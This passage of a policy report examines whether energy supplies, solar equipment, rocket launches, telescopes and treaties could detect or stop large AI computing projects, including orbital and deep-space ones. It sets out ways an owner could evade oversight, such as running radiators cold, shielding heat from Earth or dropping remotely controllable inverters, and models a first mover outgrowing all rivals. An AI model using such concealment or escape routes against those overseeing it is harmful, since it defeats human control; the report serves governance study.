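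Such an embargo would restrain a large project more than a small one. A gigawatt site needs about 6 gigawatts of panels. China's factories, which can make around 1,000 gigawatts a year, could produce that in two days, and it is only 0.3% of the panels already installed worldwide. An owner could buy that many second-hand, or through a company in a third country, without disturbing the market. A terawatt project would need 6,000 gigawatts of panels, or six years of China's full production. An embargo would stop that project from buying enough panels, although it could still build its own factories to make them.

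An embargo would barely affect a site that was already running. Panels lose around half a per cent of their output each year, so after twenty years without replacements the site would still have about 90% of its solar power. Batteries wear out sooner, but pv magazine reports that the common type now has a design life of twenty years. Anyone using panel factories as a chokepoint would have to act before the owner takes delivery, when it may be far from obvious that the project is dangerous.

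The chokepoint also lasts only until other countries build factories. Handmer thinks American solar manufacturing is about five years behind China's, and that the United States could carry out all four stages domestically in two years if it spent whatever that took. Patel answered that many of Handmer's forecasts assume the urgency of a world war. Recent experience suggests that two years is realistic for the last stage, module assembly, and optimistic for the rest. American factories could assemble fewer than 10 gigawatts of modules a year in 2022 and more than 50 by early 2025, but by then they could still make only a few gigawatts of cells and almost no wafers. India can now assemble over 100 gigawatts of modules a year but has much less capacity for the earlier stages.

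Factories for purified silicon are the slowest to build and often take two or three years. China also makes most of the machines that solar factories use, so it could slow its competitors by refusing to sell those. The United States, India or Europe could probably supply themselves within five years of losing Chinese supply, at a higher price. After AGI, robots might build the factories much faster, and an owner with a self-reproducing solar industry would need outside suppliers only at the start.

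### Switching off inverters

Panels and batteries produce direct current, while grids and most buildings use alternating current, so an inverter converts one into the other. Most new inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor them and update their software, and whoever controls that software can usually turn the inverters off. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, together sell more than half of the world's inverters.

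Manufacturers can change large numbers of inverters remotely and quickly. In 2015 the American company Enphase changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters in Hawaii, most of them in a single day, to help the local grid. In November 2024 some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not for use there. The cause seems to have been a commercial dispute over who could sell them in the country. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The officials who described the devices were anonymous, and no published evidence shows that anyone used them to cut off power.

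Governments can openly require this kind of control. Since September 2020, South Australia has required new home solar systems to have a company that can disconnect them remotely on the grid operator's orders. The operator first gave such an order in March 2021, on a mild, sunny day when the panels were producing more than the grid could safely handle. Lithuania, by contrast, has passed a law to stop Chinese companies from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations.

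An order sent through the inverters would be quick, and unlike an embargo it would affect equipment that was already in place. If a manufacturer sent it to every customer, it would also affect homes and clinics that use the same models. A manufacturer that knew which serial numbers were at a computing site could be more selective. But the order might work only once, because other owners would disconnect their inverters from the internet as soon as they heard about it.

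Breaking into the controls without the manufacturer's help may achieve less. In December 2025 hackers attacked around thirty wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged some of their control equipment. The grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating electricity.

An even simpler defence for the owner of an off-grid site is to do without inverters. Computer chips run on direct current, so a site with its own panels and batteries can skip the conversion to alternating current and back. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* finds that an off-grid solar system costs 17% less without inverters. Some owners may therefore remove this point of control just to save money.

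## Would energy use in space be harder to see or stop?

A computing project is easier to see in low orbit than on the ground, and its owner needs rockets from one of a few suppliers to put it there. Projects farther out would be harder to see and stop. Telescopes could miss a gigawatt project near Saturn, spacecraft would take years to reach it, and an owner with factories on the Moon or an asteroid might no longer need rockets from Earth.

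### Why projects might leave the Earth

The main attraction of space is sunlight. A satellite can follow the boundary between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets, so it needs hardly any batteries. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), an assessment from the University of Virginia, puts the output of a panel in orbit at eight times that of one on the ground. The advantage over a sunny site is smaller. Sunlight above the atmosphere is 1.36 times as strong as the light that manufacturers use to rate their panels, so a panel that is always lit averages 1.36 times its rated output. A panel in Texas averages about a quarter of its rated output, so the one in orbit produces 5.4 times as much.

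A project in orbit also needs no land, grid connection or cooling water. Farther from the Earth, about a billion times more solar energy is available than reaches the Earth, and heat released there would not count towards the Earth's waste-heat limit.

### What companies plan to launch

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised it to operate up to a million computing satellites, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. They would fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that each would carry 175 kilowatts of computing hardware on average. The full constellation, called Starmind, would therefore have 175 gigawatts, nearly six times the capacity of all the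 world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

None of it is in orbit yet. SpaceX is aiming for first launches in 2027 or 2028, and Nvidia has designed a computer with 72 AI chips for the satellites. The licence allows until November 2033 for the first satellite, 2035 for 100,000 and 2040 for the full million. The design is still changing. In June SpaceX described a 150-kilowatt satellite, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). Despite its title, the article reported an unveiling, not a launch.

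Google has started much smaller, with a prototype carrying four AI chips that its research effort, Project Suncatcher, put into orbit on 1 October. The satellite has about a kilowatt of solar power (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google plans to launch two more next year to test the connection between them. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025. It has proposed a 5-gigawatt station with solar panels about four kilometres on a side, but has nothing close to that in orbit. China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025 and plans more than 2,000. NSDPI thinks China's motives are mainly military, because much of the country's computing capacity on the ground is idle.

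### The radiator problem

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from the chips. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Each square metre of an ideal surface at temperature T radiates a power of

P = σT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this is about 460 watts. A 175-kilowatt satellite would need at least 190 square metres of radiator, even if both sides radiated freely. At 350 kelvin it would need only 103, so engineers have good reason to run the chips hot. Real radiators have to be bigger, because they also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth.

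Cooling is hard even for Google's small prototype satellite. Its chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they get too warm, and its radiators are among its heaviest parts.

Weight matters because it is expensive to launch. NSDPI uses a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip, in which a gigawatt costs $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips. If the chips cost $50 billion, as Handmer and Patel guess, orbit would be about 2.8 times as expensive overall. The model assumes a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram. At $30 per kilogram, and with much lighter and cheaper satellites, the cost in orbit falls to $15.4 billion, slightly below the cost on the ground. According to The Next Web, Google estimates that launch might cost less than $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would make energy costs in orbit comparable to those on the ground.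 Predictions that most computing will leave the Earth before then rely heavily on SpaceX's own forecasts.

### Launch as a point of control

At the prices in McCalip's model, a gigawatt would require about 48,000 tonnes of satellites, probably more than ten times what all the world's rockets carried in 2025. SpaceX launched over 80% of that year's total, according to the investor Tunguz. Its next rocket, Starship, is supposed to carry 200 tons per flight and eventually fly every hour. At that rate, launching a gigawatt would take about ten days, and launching Starmind would take nearly five years unless the satellites became lighter. Starship has had several delays and failed tests, and the journalists Wang and Brock quote SpaceX's warning to investors that further trouble would limit the company's growth.

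Governments can observe and control launches. Those with early-warning satellites can see a rocket's exhaust from the other side of the world, and radar then tracks whatever the rocket releases. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must also approve each launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space, so a government that wanted to refuse a project could rely on an existing legal principle.

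However, existing licences are not designed for this purpose. The FCC told Starmind's critics that commercial viability was outside its remit, and it attached conditions about radio interference, spacing and deadlines. The Starmind satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use their assigned radio frequencies only as a backup, so a later constellation without radio might not need the FCC's permission.

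Refusing launches would also slowly shut down a constellation already in orbit. NSDPI expects the chips to need replacing every five to six years. If a million satellites lasted five years each, the owner would have to launch 200,000 a year, or 23 an hour, to keep the number constant. A solar-powered site on land needs new chips too, but its owner can bring them by lorry.

Launch is limited as a chokepoint because so few governments control it. Only the United States could ground SpaceX, and it could probably also stop most other companies from reaching orbit on a large scale. China has its own rockets, though NSDPI considers the country's launch capacity limited.

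### Factories that need no rockets

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, hopes to make most of the satellites on the Moon. In a statement quoted in Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026), he proposed building factories there, along with an electromagnetic track, called a mass driver, to launch the satellites into deep space. He thinks this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. The lower figure is 28 times all the energy people use today. These figures are an aspiration, since no one has built a factory on the Moon and Musk gave no date.

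However, launching a kilogram off the Moon takes only about 2.8 megajoules, 1/22 of the energy needed to escape the Earth, and there is no air to slow it down. In eight hours, a satellite that produced 100 watts per kilogram would generate enough energy to launch its own mass off the Moon.

Launch would become less of a chokepoint in stages. Lunar rock contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron, so factories in space could make panels, frames and radiators before they could make advanced chips. If chips weigh a kilogram or two per kilowatt, enough to use a gigawatt would weigh 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes. Launching them would take five to ten Starship flights, compared with about 240 if everything came from Earth. Governments that controlled launch or chip factories could still withhold flights or chips. Once factories in space could also make chips, withholding supplies from Earth would no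 longer stop a project.

### How far away can telescopes see waste heat?

Projects in low orbit are easy to see. A 100-kilowatt computing site on the ground can go unnoticed in an ordinary building, but in orbit it would need about 300 square metres of solar panels in open view. Outsiders might still not know what the satellite was computing.

At interplanetary distances, seeing energy use would depend on whether a telescope could pick up the heat. Suppose a 1-gigawatt source at 300 kelvin is 10 astronomical units away. An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Saturn is about 9.5 of them from the Sun. If the source radiates equally in all directions, its power is spread over a sphere of that radius, and the telescope receives 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre.

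Astronomers measure brightness in janskys, where one jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz of frequency. An object at 300 kelvin is brightest in the infrared, near a wavelength of 17 micrometres, where each hertz contains 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total power. Multiplying this fraction by the total power received per square metre gives 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰ watts per square metre per hertz, or about 0.1 millijansky.

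Two NASA telescopes give a sense of how faint this is. WISE mapped the whole sky at these wavelengths in 2010, before its coolant ran out. NEO Surveyor, due for launch around 2027, will search for asteroids that might hit Earth. The sensitivities in the table are approximate.

| Telescope and wavelength | Faintest source it can detect | Brightness of the 1 GW source at 10 astronomical units | Greatest distance at which it could detect the source |
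|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, 12 micrometres | 1 millijansky | 0.10 millijansky | 3 astronomical units |
| WISE, 22 micrometres | 6 millijanskys | 0.12 millijansky | 1.4 astronomical units |
| NEO Surveyor, 6 to 10 micrometres | 0.1 to 0.2 millijansky | 0.05 millijansky | 5 to 7 astronomical units |

WISE would have fallen short of detecting the source by a factor of about ten. NEO Surveyor would come much closer to detecting it, and could find the same project if it were in the asteroid belt or perhaps near Jupiter. The James Webb Space Telescope could easily detect the project at 10 astronomical units, but only if someone knew where to point the telescope. Each of its mid-infrared images covers so little sky that a full search would take more than 60 million of them.

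Observers who find an infrared source would still have to tell whether it is a project or an asteroid, because asteroids also glow in the infrared. Far from the Sun, they could tell by its temperature, since a natural object at 10 astronomical units is at about 90 kelvin. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a gigawatt project would look much like an asteroid a kilometre across. Astronomers have catalogued nearly all the asteroids of that size that come near the Earth, so a new one would attract attention.

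An owner must release the heat but can choose its temperature. At 100 kelvin, the source would be about 2,000 times fainter at 8 micrometres, in the middle of NEO Surveyor's band. It would emit most of its heat near 50 micrometres, where past all-sky surveys could detect only sources about a thousand times brighter. But radiated power falls with the fourth power of temperature, so the radiator would have to be 81 times larger, or nearly 90 square kilometres with both sides radiating. A surface that big would also reflect sunlight, so an optical telescope might find it instead unless the owner tilted it carefully.

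The owner could also put a cold shield on one side of the radiators to direct the heat away from the Earth. This would hide the project from telescopes near the Earth but make it brighter from other directions, so a few telescopes spread around the solar system would make it much harder to conceal. No government has built such a network to look for industrial heat.

### Seeing a project without being able to reach it

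A project in space may be hard to stop even when everyone can see it. As with a solar site on land, outsiders can't cut off a constellation's power. The American government could order SpaceX to switch its satellites off, but another country would have to jam their links or attack them. Jamming would keep the results from customers but wouldn't stop the computation. NSDPI points out that no single strike could disable a constellation. Shooting satellites down one by one would leave a lot of debris in their orbit. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, it created more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track.

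Distance makes a project in space harder to stop. A radio command takes 83 minutes to travel 10 astronomical units, which is a minor delay if the equipment there responds to it. If it doesn't, a spacecraft has to make the trip. The Cassini probe took nearly seven years to reach Saturn, and New Horizons, which didn't stop there, took 2.4 years to pass Saturn's orbit. An industry that doubled every six months would grow about 28-fold in 2.4 years and 16,000-fold in seven. Better rockets would shorten the journey, but the project's owner would probably have them too.

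### Could the first to arrive outgrow everyone else?

MacAskill fears that the first to reach the solar system's energy could outgrow all rivals. The first mover wouldn't need to be powerful already. Suppose industry on Earth uses 500 terawatts and can't safely give off more heat, while a smaller rival has 1 gigawatt in space. If the rival's space industry doubles every six months, it needs 19 doublings, or nine and a half years, to overtake industry on Earth, and it can keep growing after that.

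Exponential growth would also make the danger easy to underestimate. In 2013 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg modelled machines that took the planet Mercury apart and turned it into solar collectors around the Sun. In their model the job took 31 years, but the machines mined 99% of the material in the last four. For the first 27 years, someone who judged the project by its size would have seen little cause for alarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that each collector took five years to build, but an economy run by AI may build them far faster.

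Critics doubt that anyone would get the necessary head start. They argue that machines that can build more machines in space could do the same on Earth, where it's easier, so every country that had them would already be growing as fast as it could. One country might win on Earth before space mattered. If several went to space together, none would have much of a lead. If two projects both double in size every six months, a one-year head start makes the first four times as large as the second, and the ratio stays at four while they grow at the same rate. If they doubled every month, the ratio would be 4,096, so the critics' argument is much weaker for very fast growth.

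Another objection is that a rival on Earth with better AI might defeat an owner with far more energy. An owner near the Sun would also have to send that energy, or whatever it was used to produce, across tens of millions of kilometres. Radiation would damage the equipment, and latecomers could build closer to the Sun and intercept the light. One owner could still become dominant, but this is less certain than the doubling arithmetic suggests.

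The critics' best point is that a self-reproducing factory in space would be hard to develop in secret. Nobody can build one today, and developing one would probably take a larger effort than the Apollo programme. An owner might pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, but other governments would notice the launches, the hiring and the test sites long before the factory could grow on its own. After AGI, however, robots and AI systems might do much of that development with few people involved, and the first shipment from Earth might be quite small. The launch would still be visible, but outsiders would have to recognise what it was carrying.

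## Could energy limits hold between states without a world government?

No higher authority can cut off a state's electricity the way a government can cut off a company's. Each state controls the power stations on its own territory and can give a favoured project as much of their output as it likes. Energy limits can therefore restrain a state only if that state has agreed to let others monitor it, depends on imports that others can withhold, or fears what others will do when they discover the project.

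### The atomic plans of 1946

In January 1946 the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. A board of advisers did most of the work. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and its most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March.

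The advisers proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium mines and own every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The advisers rejected letting each country run its own nuclear plants under international inspection, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would have had to judge intentions, and every country would have been tempted to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed.

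Violations would then be easy to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and some time to respond.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. It made punishment certain for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones before setting up controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to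 none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether any version could have succeeded. The Soviet government was already working on a bomb. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to stop, open its territory to foreigners and accept the judgement of a UN majority friendly to the United States. The United States would have kept its weapons in the meantime, but the Soviet government wanted it to give them up first.

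An international authority that owned every large power station would face the same problem and control much less. A country can't make an atomic bomb without uranium or something bred from it, but it can make electricity from coal, gas, wind or sunlight. Countries also want big power stations for ordinary reasons, so they would give up far more by accepting a ban on national ones than they would have by accepting a ban on national uranium mines in 1946. The plan would suit fusion best, because no one has commercial fusion plants to hand over yet.

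### Power in a draft AI treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, move nearly all AI chips into declared buildings and monitor what the chips do.

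Investigators would use electricity data partly to look for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, and give it no role at 1,000 or below. They suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure no government has turned one into a data centre. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

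At declared sites, sensors could measure power and heat continuously, alongside cameras, inspectors and checks on the reported computations. If inspectors still couldn't establish that the chips were doing only permitted work, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. This goes much further than anything in existing electricity law. In Texas, for example, the grid operator can interrupt a data centre only when there is a shortage.

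Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. That argument is convincing when the violator is a company, but if the host government is the violator, its own police guard the switch. The draft treaty also allows for chips that the coalition could disable remotely, but Scher and colleagues think such security features need another two to five years of development.

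As the draft stands, either the United States or China could apparently block a surprise inspection of itself, another weakness that Baruch would have recognised. Such an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be those two countries. If the council approves, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues also rely on each country's own intelligence work and on asylum for whistleblowers. The other side could also learn something from a refusal.

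The treaty limits computation, not power stations or factories, so it would restrain an industrial explosion only by preventing the AI that would run it. It also bans research into better algorithms. Without that ban, Scher and colleagues expect the size of site that needs monitoring to shrink threefold every year. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Avoiding such intrusions was part of the reason people looked for a physical input to control. Two powers with a veto over each other aren't a world government, but for a small country that they barred from owning AI chips, the practical difference might be small.

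### What energy embargoes have achieved

Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. During 2022 it stopped most of its pipeline deliveries. It cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April and ended supplies through Germany's main pipeline around the start of September. Deliveries to the EU fell by about 80 billion cubic metres that year. The price of gas briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times the normal price, and many fertiliser plants and aluminium smelters closed or cut production.

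But no EU country ran out of gas. Imports of liquefied gas by ship rose by around 60%, and Europeans used about 13% less gas, helped by a mild winter. Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and opened its first in December. The EU kept supporting Ukraine, and Russia lost its best gas customer. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect consumers. Poorer countries were hurt too. When Pakistan tried to buy liquefied gas that July, no seller made an offer.

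The Hormuz crisis of 2026 affected more countries. Early in the year, war closed the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its liquefied gas. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid it, but Qatar had no other route for its gas. In March the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. This was their largest release ever, and it equaled about 20 days of the strait's usual oil traffic. Asian power companies burned more coal in place of gas. Pakistan and Sri Lanka put public offices on a four-day week to save fuel.

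Both crises did great economic damage, but a computing project could have survived either one. A one-gigawatt gas-fired site needs about 2 billion cubic metres of gas a year. The gas that Europe lost in 2022 would have supplied nearly forty such sites, so a government in Europe's position could have kept one running by closing a few more fertiliser plants. An embargo lets the target state decide which users lose their supply, and that state would probably protect the project it cared about most.

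The two leading AI powers are also hard to embargo. The United States exports more energy than it imports. China buys most of its oil and around 40% of its gas abroad, but more than half of its electricity comes from coal, nearly all of it mined in China, and only about 3% comes from gas. An oil embargo would stop China's lorries long before its data centres. It would do more harm to an industrial build-up, which has to move ore and steel, but the spread of electric lorries is steadily reducing that harm.

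### How long would outsiders have?

Outsiders who found a forbidden project could protest, impose sanctions, start a matching project, sabotage it or bomb it. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate from there.

Responses to secret nuclear programs have varied widely in speed. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions more than four years later, in December 2006. An economy that doubled every seven months would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. Israel obtained photographs of a secret Syrian reactor in about March 2007 and bombed it that September without waiting for permission. Sabotage can be less dangerous than bombing, but its effects may not last. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, and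 Iran soon replaced them.

Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A country that could build a terawatt project would probably have them, or have an ally that did, so a threat to bomb its power plants would be much less credible.

Building a new gigawatt computing site takes two years, which would leave time for sanctions and negotiation. There would be far less time if a government misused an existing site. The treaty's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in under three hours. A run 500 times larger, roughly the size of the one behind Grok 4, would take them two months, and power meters might not reveal that the site's use had changed.

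Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place shortens the warning. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers chose the weaker option because people would keep much more of the benefit of existing AI.

### Are chips a better chokepoint than energy?

Chip production is far more concentrated than energy production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and no other company can match its methods for packaging them with memory at a comparable scale. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

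| Input | Suppliers | How hard it is to replace | Visibility | What happens if supplies stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Dozens of exporting countries | About a year, at great cost | Pipelines and tankers are easy to see | Stored gas lasts for days to months |
| Large gas turbines | Three main manufacturers | Smaller turbines, engines or solar panels can do the job | Usually visible at the site | They run until they need special parts, after a few years |
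| Solar panels and batteries | Mostly Chinese companies | Perhaps five years for a new supply chain | Large farms stand out, rooftops don't | They work for about 20 years |
| Advanced AI chips | TSMC makes almost all | Very hard, though China makes some of its own | Easy to count at the factory, hard to find later | They work for several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | Very hard | Easy to count at the factory | Finished chips already contain it |
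| EUV machines | ASML alone | No substitute at present | Few machines, each the size of a bus | They work for years with ASML's parts and engineers |

Restricting chips is the better way to prevent a large computing project from starting, because a country that can't buy chips has few alternatives, while one that can't buy gas has many. Restricting energy is better for stopping a project that already has its chips, because the site needs a continuous supply of fuel or grid power. Energy loses this advantage once the site's owner has installed enough solar panels and batteries.

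The two controls can also support each other. Scher and colleagues report that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At about a kilowatt each, the chips would draw between 100 megawatts and a gigawatt. Inspectors who had lost track of them could still look for the power use if the buyers had put enough chips in one place.

Concentrated chip production is also a danger, because a blockade of Taiwan could halt the factories on which everyone's chip controls depend. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, gets nearly half its electricity from gas, and stores less than two weeks' supply of the fuel. China would lose less from a shutdown if its own chip industry caught up.

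Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the supply chain to disperse in the next few years, and they think building a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible today. They warn that secret factories would become easier to build if dangerous projects needed fewer and simpler chips. Chip controls would also restrain industry less, since a mine or a steelworks may be able to run on older chips, which many more factories can make.

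### Why competition could undo restraint

In an interview with Moorhouse for Forethought, Binder says he thinks competition makes it very hard to hold growth back. If one American state banned robots, factories would open in a neighboring state. If the United States alone limited its growth, China would end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries limited growth, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country for as long as the agreement lasted, while the potential profits tempted each of them. A country that pulled ahead could outproduce the others in weapons.

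The lead might also widen by itself. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a lead in AGI that feeds on itself until rivals can no longer catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a simple model in which larger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years, and k sets how much size speeds up growth. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another, so it initially grows at 20% a year and the other at 10%. After four years, the first is five times its original size and the second has grown by two-thirds, so the first is now six times as large as the second.

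Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If all the other countries traded among themselves, a country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow them, and the United States has a quarter today. Forethought considers it possible for the United States to pass half, since its share would reach about 70% if AI raised it as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. A more convincing objection is that laggards can copy the leader's technology, which the leader could prevent only with a large and well-coordinated effort. Copying also makes restraint easier, because a country that keeps its promise while another cheats has less to fear if it can catch up later.

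Authoritarian governments may have an advantage in this competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they could make their people save more and could ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output doubles every 20 months. A rival that started at the same size but reinvested enough to double every 12 months would be four times as large after five years.

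The historical evidence is mixed. Autocracies seem to have industrialised faster by measures such as steel production and energy use, but the Soviet Union invested a very large share of its output for decades and still fell behind. Democracies have also accepted enormous cuts in consumption during wars.

These differences could make an agreement easier to reach if it covered both computing and industry. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power plants much faster. A limit on new power stations would therefore hold China back more, while a limit on training runs would hold the United States back more, as long as American companies lead in AI. A treaty with both limits would require each country to give up the race it was more likely to win.

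### Can visibility keep an agreement stable?

The case for energy monitoring between rivals is that each would see early whether the other was keeping its word. How much this helps depends on what the rivals want. Suppose both would rather hold back together than race, because racing could end in war or in AI that nobody controls, but each is afraid of holding back alone. A state might then value the outcomes like this:

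- both hold back: 10;
- it races and the other holds back: 8;
- both race: 4;
- it holds back and the other races: 0.

If the state can't see what its rival is doing, it should hold back only when it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If monitoring would reveal a violation early enough for the state to catch up most of the way, its worst outcome rises from 0 to 3, and the threshold falls to one-third. Both governments still want the same outcome, but they need much less trust to reach it.

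Binder's argument is stronger if a state would rather race alone than have everyone hold back. Visibility then helps only by reducing what a state can gain by cheating. If both economies can grow equally fast, a six-month delay before the other state responds gives the cheating state a lead of about 1.8 times when they double every seven months, but more than 2,000 times when they double every 16 days. Mutual visibility could therefore help stabilize an agreement in the early years of an industrial explosion, but would be of little use later unless states responded almost automatically.

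The United States and the Soviet Union kept a similar limit without trusting each other. In 1972 they froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The freeze held, but both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads rose by thousands. A limit on gigawatts would encourage the same response, since owners could get more computing from each gigawatt.

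Unlike missile launchers, power stations also have ordinary uses. A government that saw its rival building fifty of them might wrongly conclude that the rival was breaking out of the agreement, and start racing in response. Both sides could reduce this risk by announcing new plants and their customers years in advance and letting inspectors check.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are about as hard to hide as power stations. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. They built more cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Japan, unhappy with its smaller allowance, gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave. Britain began work on two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Two years' notice was enough for Japan's rivals to prepare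 because a battleship took about four years to build.
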